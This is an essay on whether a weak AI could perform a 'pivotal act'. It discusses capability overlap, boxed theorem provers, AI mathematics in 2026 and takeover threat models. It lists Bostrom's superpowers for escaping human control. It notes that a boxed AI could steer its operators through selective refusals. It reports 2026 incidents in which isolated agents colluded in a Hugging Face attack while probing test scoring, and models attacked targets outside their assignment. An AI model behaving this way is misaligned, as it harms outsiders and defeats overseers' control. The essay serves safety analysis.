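In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and then cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026). The evaluators would resemble the auditors in the draft treaty, but neither company agreed to limit training. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September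 2026).

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. It has no legal force. The Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (September 2026) that Trump had promised not to hold AI back.

In September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the United States and China that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China says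 dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*).

In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the agenda for the US-China AI dialogue in a speech quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and to keep human judgment in command. Scher and colleagues had listed government hotlines and shared testing standards among the steps countries could take before they were ready for a treaty. They also listed tracking the world's AI chips, which Bessent did not mention. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported that he planned to advance the dialogue at Trump's next meeting with Xi, in Shenzhen, and that he warned against illusions about how far apart the two countries are on AI.

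## Why the ability to do one task brings the ability to do others

Governments that agreed on a pause could enforce most of it with ordinary inspectors. Each of the other acts needs an AI that can do science nobody has done. The table compares the acts on five questions.

| | Melting every GPU | Building aligned successors | Emulating researchers | Pausing by agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What new knowledge? | Molecular machines that nobody has built | Ways to align systems smarter than people | How synapses change, and a much faster kind of computer | Little, apart from chips that report their own use |
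| How long unaided? | Years, while the machines suppress new chips | Hours for an experiment, much longer for a whole project | Months of laboratory work, which people could divide up | Hours or days |
| Physical action? | All over the world | None | In one laboratory | None, since inspectors do it |
| Must it model people? | Not to design the machines | In great detail, according to Yudkowsky | Neurons, but preferably not whole minds | Only if AI does the persuading |
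| Can humans check it? | Not before release | Experiments yes, the final verdict barely | Gross faults yes, slow changes no | Mostly, since experts and rivals can test it |

Inventing molecular machines and working out how synapses change both require an AI to form hypotheses, plan tests and learn from the results. An AI that can do one of these tasks may therefore be nearly able to do the other. This capability overlap is a problem for developers who hope to build an AI that can perform one pivotal act but nothing more dangerous. If the ability to melt GPUs comes with the ability to seize power, they have to align an AI that has both.

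### Four kinds of overlap

Sometimes one task contains another. Yudkowsky's plan to melt GPUs and Arbital's plan to upload researchers both begin with an AI that can build nanotechnology, so an AI that can carry out either plan can do part of the other. No training method can remove this overlap, because it follows from the tasks themselves. The overlap is only partial, since an AI that can build nanomachines might still be unable to find smuggled chips or read a brain.

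Two tasks can also use the same skill even when neither is part of the other. An engineer who secures a monitoring chip and a cheat who breaks into it both need to find its flaws.

Training an AI for one task may also improve its ability at another that looks quite different. *MARO* (2026) describes language models that became better at mathematics by learning from simulated social interaction. Complex social settings helped more than simple ones. Developers can measure this kind of transfer and may be able to reduce it by changing what they train on.

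Finally, an AI that is good at improving AI might give itself every other ability. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed this in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he listed six "cognitive superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading guide to that chapter, summarises them:

- intelligence amplification, for making itself smarter
- strategizing, for reaching distant goals against opposition
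- social manipulation, for winning support and escaping human control
- hacking, for stealing money and computers
- technology research, for creating weapons and surveillance
- economic productivity, for earning money to spend on the rest

An AI has one of these superpowers only if it is far ahead of the others around it. It might start with just one and use it to gain the rest. For example, an AI with a great talent for AI research but no social skills could build those skills for itself. One participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 8* thought this made intelligence amplification much more important than the other five superpowers. Another replied that an AI could start from several of them. An AI that was superb at manipulation could persuade human researchers to improve it, and one that was good at hacking or business could pay them to do so.

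Building aligned successors is intelligence amplification, so of the four acts, it requires abilities that overlap most with those needed for other tasks. This overlap is also the easiest for people to interrupt. An AI that can improve AI still needs chips and time to develop any other ability, and its overseers can refuse to provide them. Refusing them would not stop an AI from hacking if it already knew how.

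Whether better AI research would improve everything else also depends on what intelligence is. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* criticizes Bostrom for shifting between several meanings, including the ability to do most of the mental tasks humans can do and a quantity measurable on a single scale. If intelligence is a single quantity, raising it improves every skill at once, but if it is a collection of abilities, someone or something has to work on each one.

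### Red cars and blue cars

Yudkowsky's argument for overlap, in Ngo and Yudkowsky's first conversation, was mostly about shared skills. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Hard tasks are searches. The problem solver looks for an action that, given how the world works, leads to a result with a high score. Even mathematicians do this when they prove smaller theorems on the way to a larger one.
2. Much the same mental machinery makes these searches work in every subject. Humans have a part of the brain for vision but none for designing cars, and they design cars anyway. The reasoning that people use for chipping handaxes and dealing with other people also lets them prove theorems.
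3. Training that pushes an AI far enough on one hard task will tend to find this machinery, because the machinery is what gets results.
4. An AI that is sufficiently superhuman at one such task will therefore be able, or nearly able, to do many others, including taking over the world.

He compared this to driving. Nobody can build a system that drives red cars very well but is far from being able to drive blue ones. Even if the system has never seen a blue car and doesn't need to drive one to drive red ones, it has the ability, because a car's colour makes no difference to how it is driven. He said that if the ability to drive blue cars is dangerous, developers who build a system to drive red ones are taking on that danger.

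He thought that how soon the overlap becomes dangerous depends on the task. He expected the danger to come relatively late in theorem proving. He was more worried about anything profitable, and about every task he could think of that would save the world.

The argument depends mostly on the second step. Yudkowsky said he had repeatedly failed to explain the shared machinery to people, and suspected that they would need to work through exercises to see it. He argued instead that someone who doesn't know what theorem proving requires will imagine it is more separate from other skills than it is. Ngo could therefore expect to move towards Yudkowsky's view as he learned more, even before knowing what he would learn.

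Yudkowsky had some evidence for this. In an earlier debate, the economist Robin Hanson had expected developers to train AI on many separate subjects, with little carrying over between them. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, turned out to be far more general than Hanson expected, and even more general and simpler in design than Yudkowsky had argued AI would be. Ngo agreed that GPT-3 counted against Hanson's view, but he thought it also counted against Yudkowsky's, since it could reason about many things while showing little sign of pursuing goals.

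The car example illustrates the claim but doesn't support it. Paint clearly doesn't affect driving, but nobody knows whether designing a molecule and overthrowing a government differ as little as driving two cars of different colors, or as much as driving a car and flying a plane.

### Shallow and deep problem-solving

Yudkowsky explained GPT-3 by distinguishing shallow patterns from deep ones. A shallow system has memorised a vast number of patterns and fails on problems slightly outside them, while a deep system has learned something that works on new kinds of problems. As an example, he said he would have liked to predict that GPT-4 might learn to calculate 27 × 18 without being able to find the area of a rectangle 27 metres by 18 metres. He admitted that Codex, OpenAI's programming model, had already shown that these two abilities were very close together.

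The distinction makes his view harder to test. In a later conversation, Ngo asked Yudkowsky about a future model that could hold its own in a debate with an economics professor. Yudkowsky thought a model could do that without any ability to do science, if it was repeating points from the internet. He also didn't rule out shallow systems producing papers that reviewers liked, because he had a low opinion of reviewers. Ngo pointed out that this left few tests on which the two would predict different results.

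### Ngo's replies

Ngo accepted that ignorance distorts people's estimates, but said it could also distort them in the other direction, because people who don't know how human abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, giving the example that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears would assume that any mind that could see could also hear. Pointing to people's ignorance therefore doesn't establish which way they are wrong. Finding that out requires some knowledge of how the abilities work, which Yudkowsky had been unable to convey.

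Ngo also thought that agency comes in degrees, so an AI might be able to reason about how to affect the world well enough to do good science but not well enough to run a company. Yudkowsky replied that the amount of this reasoning mattered less than the facilities needed to do any of it. He said that making a single mRNA vaccine in the 16th century would have been almost as hard as making a hundred million, because the difficulty lies in being able to make any.

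That works well for vaccines, where most of what's needed is knowledge and equipment. Planning seems different, since a chess program can search through the consequences of its moves far better than any person but can't plan a holiday. Yudkowsky allowed for systems like this. He described one that reasons about causes in a single domain programmed in advance, using a part of the system that its makers could separate from the rest, but he couldn't see how anyone would save the world with it.

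Ngo also replied that training shapes which abilities appear together. Humans evolved having to survive all day, among other people who rewarded them for gaining power. Genes couldn't pass on what parents had learned, so each child had to learn about the world from scratch, which favoured minds that could learn almost anything. Yudkowsky agreed with much of this account. Ngo inferred that an AI trained to answer scientific questions could become excellent at science while lacking long-term memory or self-awareness, because its training hadn't rewarded them. Yudkowsky thought training might produce such traits by chance if they were even slightly useful for the task.

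Ngo's argument depends on developers choosing to leave some skills out, but they have strong reasons to include them. Customers will pay for an AI that can work for a week without supervision, and companies now train for this directly. An AI scientist that forgets its work after a few days may be possible, but most laboratories are not trying to sell one.

### Superhuman services

K. Eric Drexler, who wrote *Nanosystems*, later argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) that superhuman AI need not be a single general agent. He described "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a bounded job and together could do anything a general AI could, including developing new services.

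An AI can know a great deal about the world while having a very narrow task. His best example is translation. A superhuman translator would benefit from knowing a great deal about history, chemistry and human psychology, but its job is over once it has turned one text into another. Optimizing it for quality and low cost would push it to use all its computing power on translating, leaving none for long-term schemes.

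Drexler also distinguished learning from competence. A perfectly general learning method could acquire any skill, but a system built with it may not have acquired them all. Training takes time, data and computing power, and developers decide how to allocate these. He also envisioned AI research spread across many tools, with people choosing which applications to build, so no single system would be improving itself.

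Drexler's view and Yudkowsky's are more compatible than they look, because Yudkowsky was talking about what a system could easily become and Drexler about what developers have reason to build and run. An AI translator that understands human psychology might need only modest changes to become a manipulator, even if nobody ever makes those changes. Drexler acknowledged that widespread AI services could help people build dangerous agents and empower bad actors.

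The market no longer matches his picture in one respect. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* observes that AlphaGo was superhuman at the board game Go and useless for anything else, but most prominent models now at least try to do everything. Companies do sell them as services, but the same underlying model may translate a letter for one customer and look for security flaws for another.

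### Mathematics as a test

Ngo and Yudkowsky both thought that mathematics might be an exception to dangerous generality. Ngo imagined an AI that was far better than humans at proving theorems but had no goals about the real world. Yudkowsky thought that such a system would plausibly be much easier to build than other superhuman AI. Like AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for learning board games, it would still need a part to direct its search, but that part might not have to think about itself.

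AI has since become very good at mathematics. In 2025, an experimental OpenAI model scored 35 out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, the best score in July 2025 was about 5%. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), though by then Epoch AI had corrected the problems and removed some. Epoch AI then declared the test saturated.

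OpenAI then turned to unsolved problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that the equations for fluid motion can break down in a finite time, a question that had been open for about 90 years. In October, the company published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had given an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant.

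Most of these manuscripts still need checking. By late November, about 42% of the main results had a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI had withdrawn three papers because of a significant error. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expected some proofs to contain serious mistakes. OpenAI said that one prompt to one AI agent had produced nearly every paper. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advised treating this claim as unverified until outsiders could use the model and repeat the work.

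Even a Lean proof needs some human judgement. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes didn't match the paper published with it. Hansen thought the code probably contained a different solution from the one in the paper.

Two later results have better support. In October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically sound. On 10 November a committee of five outside physicists said they were satisfied that the Lean code proved the right statement, though they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written version (Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*). Ten days later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had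 proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checking programs.

Yudkowsky said people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He compared the announcement to a private company revealing that it had made a million tons of partly enriched uranium. Understanding AI considered the opposite possibility, that this kind of intelligence doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and code, in which case AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

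The proofs may help to show whether a shallow or a deep theorem prover produced them. The shallow theorem prover Yudkowsky imagined in 2021 was meant for a problem "only mildly far out of human reach", and some of the recent results could fit that description. The Yang–Mills proof extends techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and the physicist Edward Witten believes ten Balabans could have finished that proof by the 1990s. He thinks the other half of the problem, which has no such starting point, is still far off. The Riemann hypothesis may not have been so far out of reach either. Alessandro Maria Masullo had been sharing a 900-page draft proof, written without AI, for months before Alpöge's announcement, though mathematicians haven't finished checking it.

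If experts find a new idea in the 17 million lines, that would be good evidence of deep problem-solving, but if they find only familiar methods applied more patiently than a human could manage, shallow problem-solving could still explain the result. Either way, a correct proof of an open problem is more than a rearrangement of sentences from the internet, which is how Yudkowsky described GPT-3's efforts at science.

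Both men had discussed a specialised theorem prover, not the systems that did this work. OpenAI said that its 2025 model was a general-purpose reasoner that it hadn't trained specifically for the Olympiad, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. The ten new results in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026) came from an internal version of Astra, the model that OpenAI later placed at its Critical level for cyber attacks. So the developers of the best AI mathematicians didn't try to keep mathematics separate from everything else, and their success can't show whether that was possible.

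It also doesn't show that mathematics made Astra good at hacking, since OpenAI also wanted a model that was good at programming. These models' abilities in other areas vary widely. Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering for two research papers in 2026, but both were rejected. The unreleased model behind the 722 manuscripts may be better, but outsiders can't test it.

### Do abilities rise together?

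AI models that score well on one benchmark, or standard test of AI ability, tend to score well on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compared how models rank on different benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two tests of mathematics, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds. (The method note swaps these two figures, but they are close either way.) *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks.

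This could mean that every test measures one underlying ability, as Yudkowsky's argument might suggest. Epoch AI calls this the "deep" explanation. The "contingent" explanation is that the abilities are separate, and that companies work on all of them because customers want them all.

A simple calculation shows how hard it is to tell these apart. Suppose each score has two parts, one that reflects general progress up to the model's release date and another that is specific to the test. If the first part varies *s* times as much as the second, measured in standard deviations, any two tests will have a correlation of

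s² / (s² + 1)

With *s* at 1.7, the correlation is 0.74 and a single factor accounts for about 74% of the variation, which is almost exactly what the study of 156 models found. Yet in this example no skill helps with any other, and the skills are correlated only because developers have improved them all over time. Among models released within a few months of each other, *s* might be only 0.5, and the correlation would fall to 0.2.

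There is some sign of such a fall in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), which compared models within shorter periods on four benchmarks. One factor accounted for 92% of the variation in 2023 and early 2024, but 64% after companies began releasing models that reason at length before they answer. The second figure is weak evidence because it rests on only four models. Krakauer also warns against treating a statistical factor as a cause. Researchers on human intelligence have also argued for over a century about whether the general factor is a real thing in the mind or just a summary of the scores.

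Epoch AI found a second, smaller pattern in its data, which a staff member recognised as "Claude". Anthropic's models had been unusually good at long practical tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on programming, and this had not made its models exceptional at mathematics, which is slight evidence for the contingent explanation. That evidence may be out of date, now that Claude has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

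Training experiments give more direct evidence, because researchers can train a model on one subject and test it on another. The results are mixed:

- *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that training on mathematics raised the average score on puzzles from 9% to between 21% and 24%, but made the models worse at programming.
- *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) examined more than 20 models that were good at mathematics. In some of them the improvement carried over to other subjects, and in others it didn't.
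- *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that mathematics, programming and science gained from training on other subjects. Logic, simulation and work with tables mostly needed training of their own.
- *When Domains Interact* (2026) found much the same in a small model. Training on any of four subjects improved its mathematics, while logic and puzzles barely improved unless it trained on them directly.

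Training on other subjects seems to improve models' mathematics unusually easily. This may be because they have already been trained on a great deal of mathematics, so almost any practice in reasoning helps them use it. These experiments therefore can't show how much a model would learn about an unfamiliar subject from training on a familiar one. Most of the experiments also involve systems much weaker than the superhuman ones Yudkowsky had in mind.

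Skill at one kind of task may also predict skill at another much better than the reverse. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes an experiment in which judges compared records of models at work to predict how capable each model was. Records of long practical tasks, such as programming, predicted ability in mathematics and science about as well as records from those subjects did. But predictions of programming ability had 18 times as much error when they came from records of mathematics instead of programming, and predictions of cyber ability had 4.4 times as much. If this holds for the newest models, an AI that can hack is probably good at mathematics, but seeing an AI prove theorems gives little warning of whether it can hack.

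### Where ability stays uneven

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab compared models with people on four scales instead of one. In late August 2026, *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) placed the leading models above every group of humans in scientific knowledge. On one chemistry test, the best model scored 81% and human experts scored 43%. In long practical tasks, the models had only just reached the level of a skilled generalist, and in abstract puzzles they were still below the experts. The lab had only 6% of the scores needed for a complete comparison. It cautioned that results on the science tests depend more on broad recall than on the ability to do research.

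Planning is another weakness. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) found that language, factual memory and social understanding were among the strongest abilities of the models it tested. Planning actions and working out how to achieve a goal were among the weakest, and taking over the world would require a lot of both.

AI is further behind on physical tasks. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) quotes figures that put robots' success rate on real household tasks at only 12%. It also describes a 2025 experiment in which models ran a simulated vending-machine business. All of them sometimes got stuck in a pattern of mistakes from which they never recovered, and running out of memory didn't seem to be the reason. Newer models may well do better.

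This pattern fits Ngo's view in 2021 that mathematics is closer to pattern recognition than a chief executive's work is, since an executive needs long-term memory, motivation and consistency over long periods. Yudkowsky said it would be odd if AIs could run their own corporations for a long time while still being poor at science. Something closer to the opposite has happened, with AI producing new mathematics before it could reliably run a vending machine. Yudkowsky's argument didn't rule this out, because he expected theorem proving to be among the safer specialities.

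Yudkowsky has a better record than Hanson on the breadth of AI. He expected much more to carry over between subjects, and general models have largely replaced specialised ones. He gave few dates or thresholds, though. When Ngo asked whether he had made any predictions between 2008 and 2015 about what AI would be able to do before AGI, he couldn't think of any. His firmest guess was that in science, training without much general intelligence would stop short of what even a rather unintelligent human could do. Either today's AI mathematicians have a good deal of general intelligence, or that guess was wrong.

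Ngo expected AI to become strongly superhuman at understanding the world, and at narrower tasks like alignment research, before it became strongly superhuman at gaining power. The first part of this prediction is starting to look right for mathematics, but nobody has shown it for alignment research. The order in which the remaining abilities will arrive is still unknown.

### Ability and aims

An AI that could take over the world might not want to. In Yudkowsky's example, developers can't build a system that can drive only red cars, but they could try to align one to refuse to drive blue cars even though it can. Soares suggested that Yudkowsky and Ngo might really disagree about whether an AI capable of a pivotal act would, by default, use its outputs to steer the future. Ngo thought this question mattered for an AI that did alignment research, but not necessarily for most other pivotal acts.

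Drexler drew on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can serve almost any goal. He pointed out that a highly intelligent AI could therefore have a modest goal, such as finishing a translation and stopping, although people usually cite the thesis to warn that such an AI could have terrible goals.

Yudkowsky had a separate reason to expect bad aims. He argued that training an AI hard towards a target tends to make it want things that merely accompanied the target during training. For example, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, and humans ended up wanting many other things. This argument could be right or wrong however much abilities overlap. If it is right and abilities hardly overlap, a narrow AI might have the wrong aims but little power to pursue them.

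Overlap between abilities makes any mistake about the AI's aims more dangerous. The developers of an AI that could only melt GPUs would just need it to melt the right things and stop. If it could also hack, persuade and build more AI, they would need it to refrain from all of these, including in situations they had never thought to test.

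## Whether a weak and safe AI could perform a pivotal act

Developers could avoid most of that burden if some pivotal act required so little ability that the AI performing it couldn't do serious harm, whatever its aims. Researchers call such an act a weak pivotal act. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky claims that people have looked for one and failed because none exists.

### Why Yudkowsky thinks no weak act exists

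His argument has four premises:

1. A pivotal act has to stop every other project that could build an AI able to destroy the world. Stopping one company leaves its competitors, which may be only months behind.
2. Stopping all of them takes a great deal of power, because they don't want to stop.
3. An AI with that much power is never safe merely because it is weak.
4. People can't do it themselves. If they could, they wouldn't need to wait for AI.

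If all four are true, any AI that can perform a pivotal act can also do enormous harm, and its developers have to align it.

Yudkowsky calls a system passively safe if its weakness alone makes it harmless, even when its aims are wrong. A sponge is passively safe, whereas a nuclear reactor core stays safe only while engineers maintain the right conditions. People often suggest using AI only for some task that seems safe. Yudkowsky answers that such a task either needs a powerful mind or, more often, would not stop a rival from destroying the world six months later.

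The argument is about three levels of ability. Let H be the most that people can do without AI, P what the act requires, and D takeover capability, the level at which an AI that tried to disempower humanity could succeed. A weak pivotal act exists only if

H < P < D

Yudkowsky puts P above both H and D. But P falls if governments help with the act, and D rises if people secure the computers and laboratories that a hostile AI would need. Ability also isn't really a single number, so an AI might be far better than people at what the act requires and far worse at what a takeover requires.

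Requiring an act to stop every other project is also stricter than the usual definition. Arbital counts uploading fifty researchers as potentially pivotal because it would greatly improve humanity's chances, even though it would stop nobody. Yudkowsky's argument therefore doesn't rule out a weak AI that greatly improves those chances without stopping every other project.

### An AI that only outputs proofs

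The safest candidate is the sealed theorem prover, which Arbital calls a Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle, after the standard axioms of set theory. It comes from a dialogue in which Alice proposes an AI that only answers questions, and Bob finds ways it could still do harm. Alice seals it in a chamber on the Moon with a single radio link. Bob worries that it will manipulate whoever reads its answers, so she limits the answers to a few bits and controls when they arrive. He still wouldn't trust it to choose between two policies. She ends up with a machine that proves theorems chosen in advance, a checker that outputs 0 or 1, and thermite to destroy the checker afterwards.

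Bob agrees that this might work but complains that it is now useless. Alice suggests asking about the Riemann hypothesis, and he asks how that would save the world. He says that most of MIRI's mathematical work is thinking up theorems, so the oracle would have put MIRI's field only a week or a month ahead. Letting the oracle suggest theorems would make it more useful, but would also let it steer people towards a dangerous AI design.

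*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI*, a reply to *AGI Ruin*, proposes a way to get much more from a boxed AI. It relies on interactive proofs, in which a checker with little computing power questions a powerful prover that it doesn't trust. In a common illustration, a colour-blind person has two balls, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. The colour-blind person hides the balls, swaps them or not at random, and asks the friend whether they have changed places. If the balls are the same colour, the friend can only guess, and has less than one chance in a million of guessing right twenty times in a row.

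By asking more elaborate questions, a fast checker can verify the answer to any problem that a computer could solve using a moderate amount of memory (formally, a polynomial amount), however long the computer would take. Operators could then extract a design through yes-or-no answers. They would write a mathematical specification and ask whether any design shorter than a given number of bits meets it. Once they knew the shortest length, they would ask whether a design of that length that meets the specification begins with 0, then determine the remaining bits the same way. For a million-bit design, finding the length would take a few dozen questions, and finding the bits would take a million more. The specification determines every answer, so a hostile AI couldn't substitute a design of its own.

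The AI could still refuse to answer, and by choosing when to refuse, it might steer the operators towards different questions, a problem the post calls potentially fatal. If the operators give up at the first refusal, the AI can only choose which of a million questions to stop at, which conveys about 20 bits. If they move on to another question each time, it can convey up to one bit per question.

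The post also rates several uses of the oracle:

| Use | Is it possible? | Would it be pivotal? |
|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems, designing software and hardware, finding software flaws | Pretty clearly | Probably not |
| Designing nanotechnology | Unclear | Clearly |
| Making AI more capable | Probably | No |
| Making AI easier to understand | Unclear | Maybe |

The only clearly pivotal use of a weak and safe AI may not be possible. It involves nanomachines that melt AI chips and nothing else, and someone would have to state that task mathematically, which is very hard.

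*Provably safe systems* (2023) makes a bolder case for mathematical AI. It argues that engineers could model physical, digital and even social systems precisely enough to define what an AI may do. An AI would have to prove an action was safe before anyone took it. Cheap, reliable hardware could check the proof, so it wouldn't matter whether the AI was aligned.

Such a proof only shows that the action is safe in the model, and someone has to make sure that the model matches the world. Even in pure mathematics, a checked proof can fail to establish the intended claim, as the mismatch between OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean proof shows. The scheme would also have to cover everyone, since a developer who didn't ask for proofs could still build a dangerous AI.

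*A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle* gives twenty problems for a "godlike" prover. One defines an AI as aligned if a simulation of everyone now alive, with infinite time to study the world the AI had made, would agree that the AI was aligned. This definition is easy to write in English, but no computer could carry it out. Commenters objected that a theorem prover needs a problem already stated in formal logic, and that people had worked for years to formalize a much simpler problem, getting an AI to make diamonds. The author replied that the list was meant only to refute the claim that provers wouldn't help at all, and guessed that two or three of the problems might be practical fairly soon.

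A sealed theorem prover could be strongly superhuman at mathematics and still fairly safe, so great ability in one field need not be dangerous. But it isn't a counterexample to Yudkowsky's argument, because nobody has found a way to use it to stop other AI projects.

### Narrow science and two strawberries

An AI scientist would be more useful than a theorem prover but harder to contain. A comment on the forum page *Feature request for the Nonlinear Library*, about Ngo and Yudkowsky's first conversation, proposes a narrow AI that knows too little about the physical world and human biology to take over. Its developers would use only answers they could verify or test.

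Most pivotal acts require some of the knowledge that these developers would hide from the AI. An AI can't help upload or enhance people if it knows nothing about human biology, and it can't invent nanomachines without detailed knowledge of the physical world. It might still be able to design chips for monitoring compliance with a treaty, but those would help only governments that had agreed to one.

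*AGI Ruin* also objects that an AI could not be trained directly on pivotal acts. Real tests of nanotechnology cost too much to repeat a million times, and people would notice failed attempts to melt GPUs. The AI would therefore have to learn from cheap, safe tasks and then apply its skills to a very different and dangerous one. Yudkowsky knows of no pivotal act that avoids this problem.

Paul Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that he expects AI to do large projects differently. He thinks early systems will learn small tasks with quick feedback, then combine their skills in big collaborations that at first include many people. He also expects AI to become very useful for research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous.

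Whether this could work for a pivotal act depends on what makes the science hard. Yudkowsky and his colleagues use the strawberry task to illustrate the level of power they mean. In this task, an AI must put two strawberries on a plate that are identical at the cellular level, but not necessarily at the molecular level. This would require biological engineering far beyond today's. The AI must also complete the task without causing a disaster, which requires restraint but much less than a full grasp of human values. One defender of the task called it similar in difficulty and kind to what an AI would have to do to stop others from destroying the world.

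Another forum participant thought the task was laborious but not mysterious. Researchers might strip a strawberry's genome to the minimum, grow the fruit away from the plant in constant conditions, and use light to control when its cells divide. The participant guessed that this would take a thousand people a hundred years. If most of that work consists of small problems, many limited AIs could share it while people checked the results. A pivotal act that was laborious in this way might not require any single AI to be capable of takeover.

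However, the plan would take too long. To finish within Yudkowsky's two-year window, the researchers would have to work fifty times as fast. Strawberries take about a month to ripen, so there would be time to grow only about two dozen crops one after another. To skip most of the trials, an AI would need much deeper insight, and it might then no longer be weak. A sceptic doubted that the plan would work at any speed, because tiny differences between cells would grow unless something inside the fruit kept correcting them.

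Critics also question whether the task is a good measure of alignment. One pointed out that a well-aligned AI might fail because the task requires it to copy a strawberry and then do nothing while 1.8 people die every second. Training an AI to care about one strawberry and then stop could be harder than aligning it for an actual pivotal act.

### What weaker systems did in 2026

Today's AI systems can't perform any of the pivotal acts, so their behaviour is evidence about whether AI below that level is safe by default. In several cases in 2026, these systems behaved unsafely.

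The attack on Hugging Face took place on 11–13 July, during a test of hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible (*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, August 2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026). About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

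According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026), Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal Anthropic model also broke into three real organisations during evaluations that Anthropic had set up incorrectly. Malicious software from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. The evaluations dated back to April, but Anthropic didn't disclose the breaches until 30 July.

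The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra in a complete simulation, with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) that Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the weaker GPT-5.6 Sol. Two models don't establish a trend, but the more capable one did this more than four times as often. OpenAI later shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

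These cases support Yudkowsky's view that people can't rely on an AI's weakness to make it safe. The agents that attacked Hugging Face apparently had no large-scale goals, but they still harmed outsiders. AI could break into real companies before it could end the danger from other AI.

This evidence is limited. Most of these systems were taking hacking tests, and all were general-purpose models that their developers had trained to work independently. A sealed theorem prover might behave very differently. None of the incidents came close to a takeover, either. People discovered what had happened, stopped some of the work and could try again, whereas Yudkowsky is concerned about a first failure that kills everyone.

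"Weak" can therefore mean too weak to take over the world, or weak enough to leave unguarded. Today's systems seem weak in the first sense but aren't in the second. If an AI like them could help with a pivotal act, its developers would need strong containment and monitoring, though a failure would probably be survivable. Christiano thinks experiments and failures at this stage can teach researchers a lot about alignment. Yudkowsky agrees that researchers can learn from weaker systems, but expects many of the worst problems to appear only in stronger ones.

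### What people can do and what they will do

The premise that people can't stop AI by themselves doesn't distinguish between ability and willingness. In a forum discussion of what counts as pivotal, one participant gave the example of destroying every chip factory on Earth with nuclear weapons. Governments could do this without AI because they already have the weapons.

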